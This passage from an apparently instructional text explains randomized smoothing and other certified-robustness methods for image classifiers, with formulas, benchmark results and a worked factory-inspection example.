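Even a small change can greatly reduce a network's accuracy when nobody chose it to cause errors. Ford and colleagues tested one of the networks trained on Gaussian noise under the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The benchmark's published files also have JPEG compression, which makes a difference that people can hardly see. The network was 57% accurate when Ford and colleagues added the noise themselves, but only 10% accurate on the published files.

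### Randomized smoothing

Developers can get a guarantee if they change how the network answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an input and return the most common answer. The resulting smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value.

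Suppose the original network answers "defective" on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, and someone then changes the photograph by $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all networks with this share, the share can fall most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. That boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away, and the change moves the photograph $\|\delta\|$ closer to it. For any network, the new share is therefore at least

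$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The majority cannot change while this is above one half, which is the case for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a share of at least 99%, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. This is the same formula as the earlier one for distance, which approximated the original network's boundary as flat. A flat boundary is the worst possible case for the majority vote, so the radius holds however curved the real boundary is.

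Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Calculate an exact binomial lower bound on its share, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

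The second step needs fresh copies for the same reason that a chosen network needs a separate test set. If 99,100 of the 100,000 fresh copies agree, the lower bound is about 99.0%.

With several classes, a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share can give a larger radius. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, states the formula as

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

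where $p_A$ is the lower bound for the top class and $p_B$ the upper bound for the runner-up. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 80\%$ and $p_B = 5\%$, the radius is 0.31, compared with 0.21 from the top class alone.

The number of copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same answer. These are the largest possible radii at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius |
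|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. At that speed, certifying the factory's 5,000 test photographs would take more than six days. Classifying a photograph without computing a certified radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the method then abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

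### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover the original network if the factory ships that without the vote. Each certificate also holds only with the stated confidence, so at 99.9%, up to five of 5,000 could be wrong on average.

Each certificate applies to a single photograph and requires no label. To make a claim about future photographs, the factory must measure the certified accuracy at radius $r$ on labelled test data. This is the share of test photographs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$, and it has a margin of error like any other test score.

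A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a certified answer can be wrong. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certified a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$. At radius 0.5, 54.65% of the images had a certificate, but only 47.62% had both a certificate and the right answer, so about 13% of the certified answers were wrong. For a vision transformer, the share was about a quarter. Wrong labels in ImageNet may account for some of these errors.

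The limit on Euclidean length excludes most ordinary corruptions. On a 224 by 224 colour image, brightening every pixel by 8 grey levels is a change of length 12. Random grain of 8 grey levels, the level expected on the factory's dimmest days, has about the same length. A radius of 0.58 covers grain of only about 0.4 grey levels. The smoothed classifier may cope well with the factory's grain, since it already adds much stronger noise, but only a noise test can show whether it does.

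That stronger noise is a problem because a $\sigma$ of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, and the factory's inspectors misjudged 30% of photographs at just 32. If the factory smoothed with noise of 8 grey levels to keep the cracks visible, a 99% share would give a radius of only 0.07.

For text, a certificate can limit the number of edits instead of a Euclidean length. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that a smoothed news-topic classifier was certified against one inserted token for 89.3% of articles, against three for 61.8% and against five for 14.6%.

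### Recent results and their cost in clean accuracy

Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an accuracy of 67% on clean images. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of clean images right. Newer systems use larger classifiers and often run each noisy copy through a diffusion model, which removes noise before the classifier sees the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give these certified accuracies on ImageNet:

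| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 or 1.0, chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The same kind of classifier, a large BEiT model, gets 88.6% of clean images right without smoothing, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Smoothing therefore lowers accuracy by about 14 points at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 33 at $\sigma = 1.0$. These figures slightly overstate the loss if the classifier abstains on some images, because abstentions count as errors.

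The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method. A second smoothed network chooses the noise strength for each image, and the final radius is no larger than the distance within which that choice is guaranteed not to change. On CIFAR-10 this took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. At most radii the method beat an earlier one that also varies the noise, but on ImageNet a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5. Its main benefit on ImageNet is that it keeps some certified accuracy at radius 2.0 while losing almost none at radius 0.

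Removing the noise also changes the images, so the defence creates a distribution shift for the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better certified results after making the classifier robust to this shift.

A certificate can also be computed without random noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network whose outputs cannot change by more than the length of the change to the input. Most of its layers multiply by matrices that preserve length. With two classes, if the sign of a score $s(x)$ decides the answer and the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of input change, the answer stays the same for any input change shorter than $|s(x)|/K$. Computing this bound takes one run of the network, and the guarantee is certain.

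The loss of accuracy is much larger. The network trained for radius 1, which had two billion weights, reached a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Cohen and colleagues had reached a certified accuracy of 37% at that radius in 2019 with a much smaller network. A second version, trained for a radius of about 0.14, had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%.

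Other work makes smoothing faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculations on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Zargarbashi and colleagues instead run the slow certification on 200 to 500 held-out, unlabelled images and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For a new image, they add noise once and approve the answer if the network's confidence is above the threshold.

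At radius 0.14, this cut the number of runs per image for a ResNet-50 from 2,000 to 51 and approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average. At most 5% of all inputs should be approved even though a change has altered their answer, but the rate can be higher for a particular class. The guarantee also requires new clean images to come from the same population as the held-out ones, so the factory would have to set the threshold again after changing its lamps.

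### Claims and the evidence they need

For a claim about worst-case error on future photographs, certified accuracy provides an upper limit and a search for harmful changes provides a lower one. A certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 means that changes within that radius can cause errors on at most 35.6% of the test images, apart from the small chance of wrong certificates. If a search within the same radius causes errors on 20% of those images, the worst-case error on them is at least 20%, but a search that finds no harmful changes does not show that the network is safe.

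The factory's claims might look like this, with invented figures:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average clean error | The network misclassifies about 4% of new photographs. | Labelled photographs of new parts that played no role in training or tuning, and a margin of error that allows for ten photographs per part |
| Average noisy error | It misclassifies about 8% of new photographs with grain of 8 grey levels. | The same photographs with noise matched to the camera, and a check that people can still see the cracks |
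| Certified radius | No change shorter than 0.07 can alter the answer on this photograph. | The smoothed classifier that the factory will use, with its noise strength, number of copies and confidence level, or a proven limit on how fast the network's output can change |
| Worst-case error | Changes of length up to 0.07 can cause errors on at most 15% of new photographs. | A certified accuracy of at least 85% at that radius on labelled test photographs, after allowing for the margin of error |
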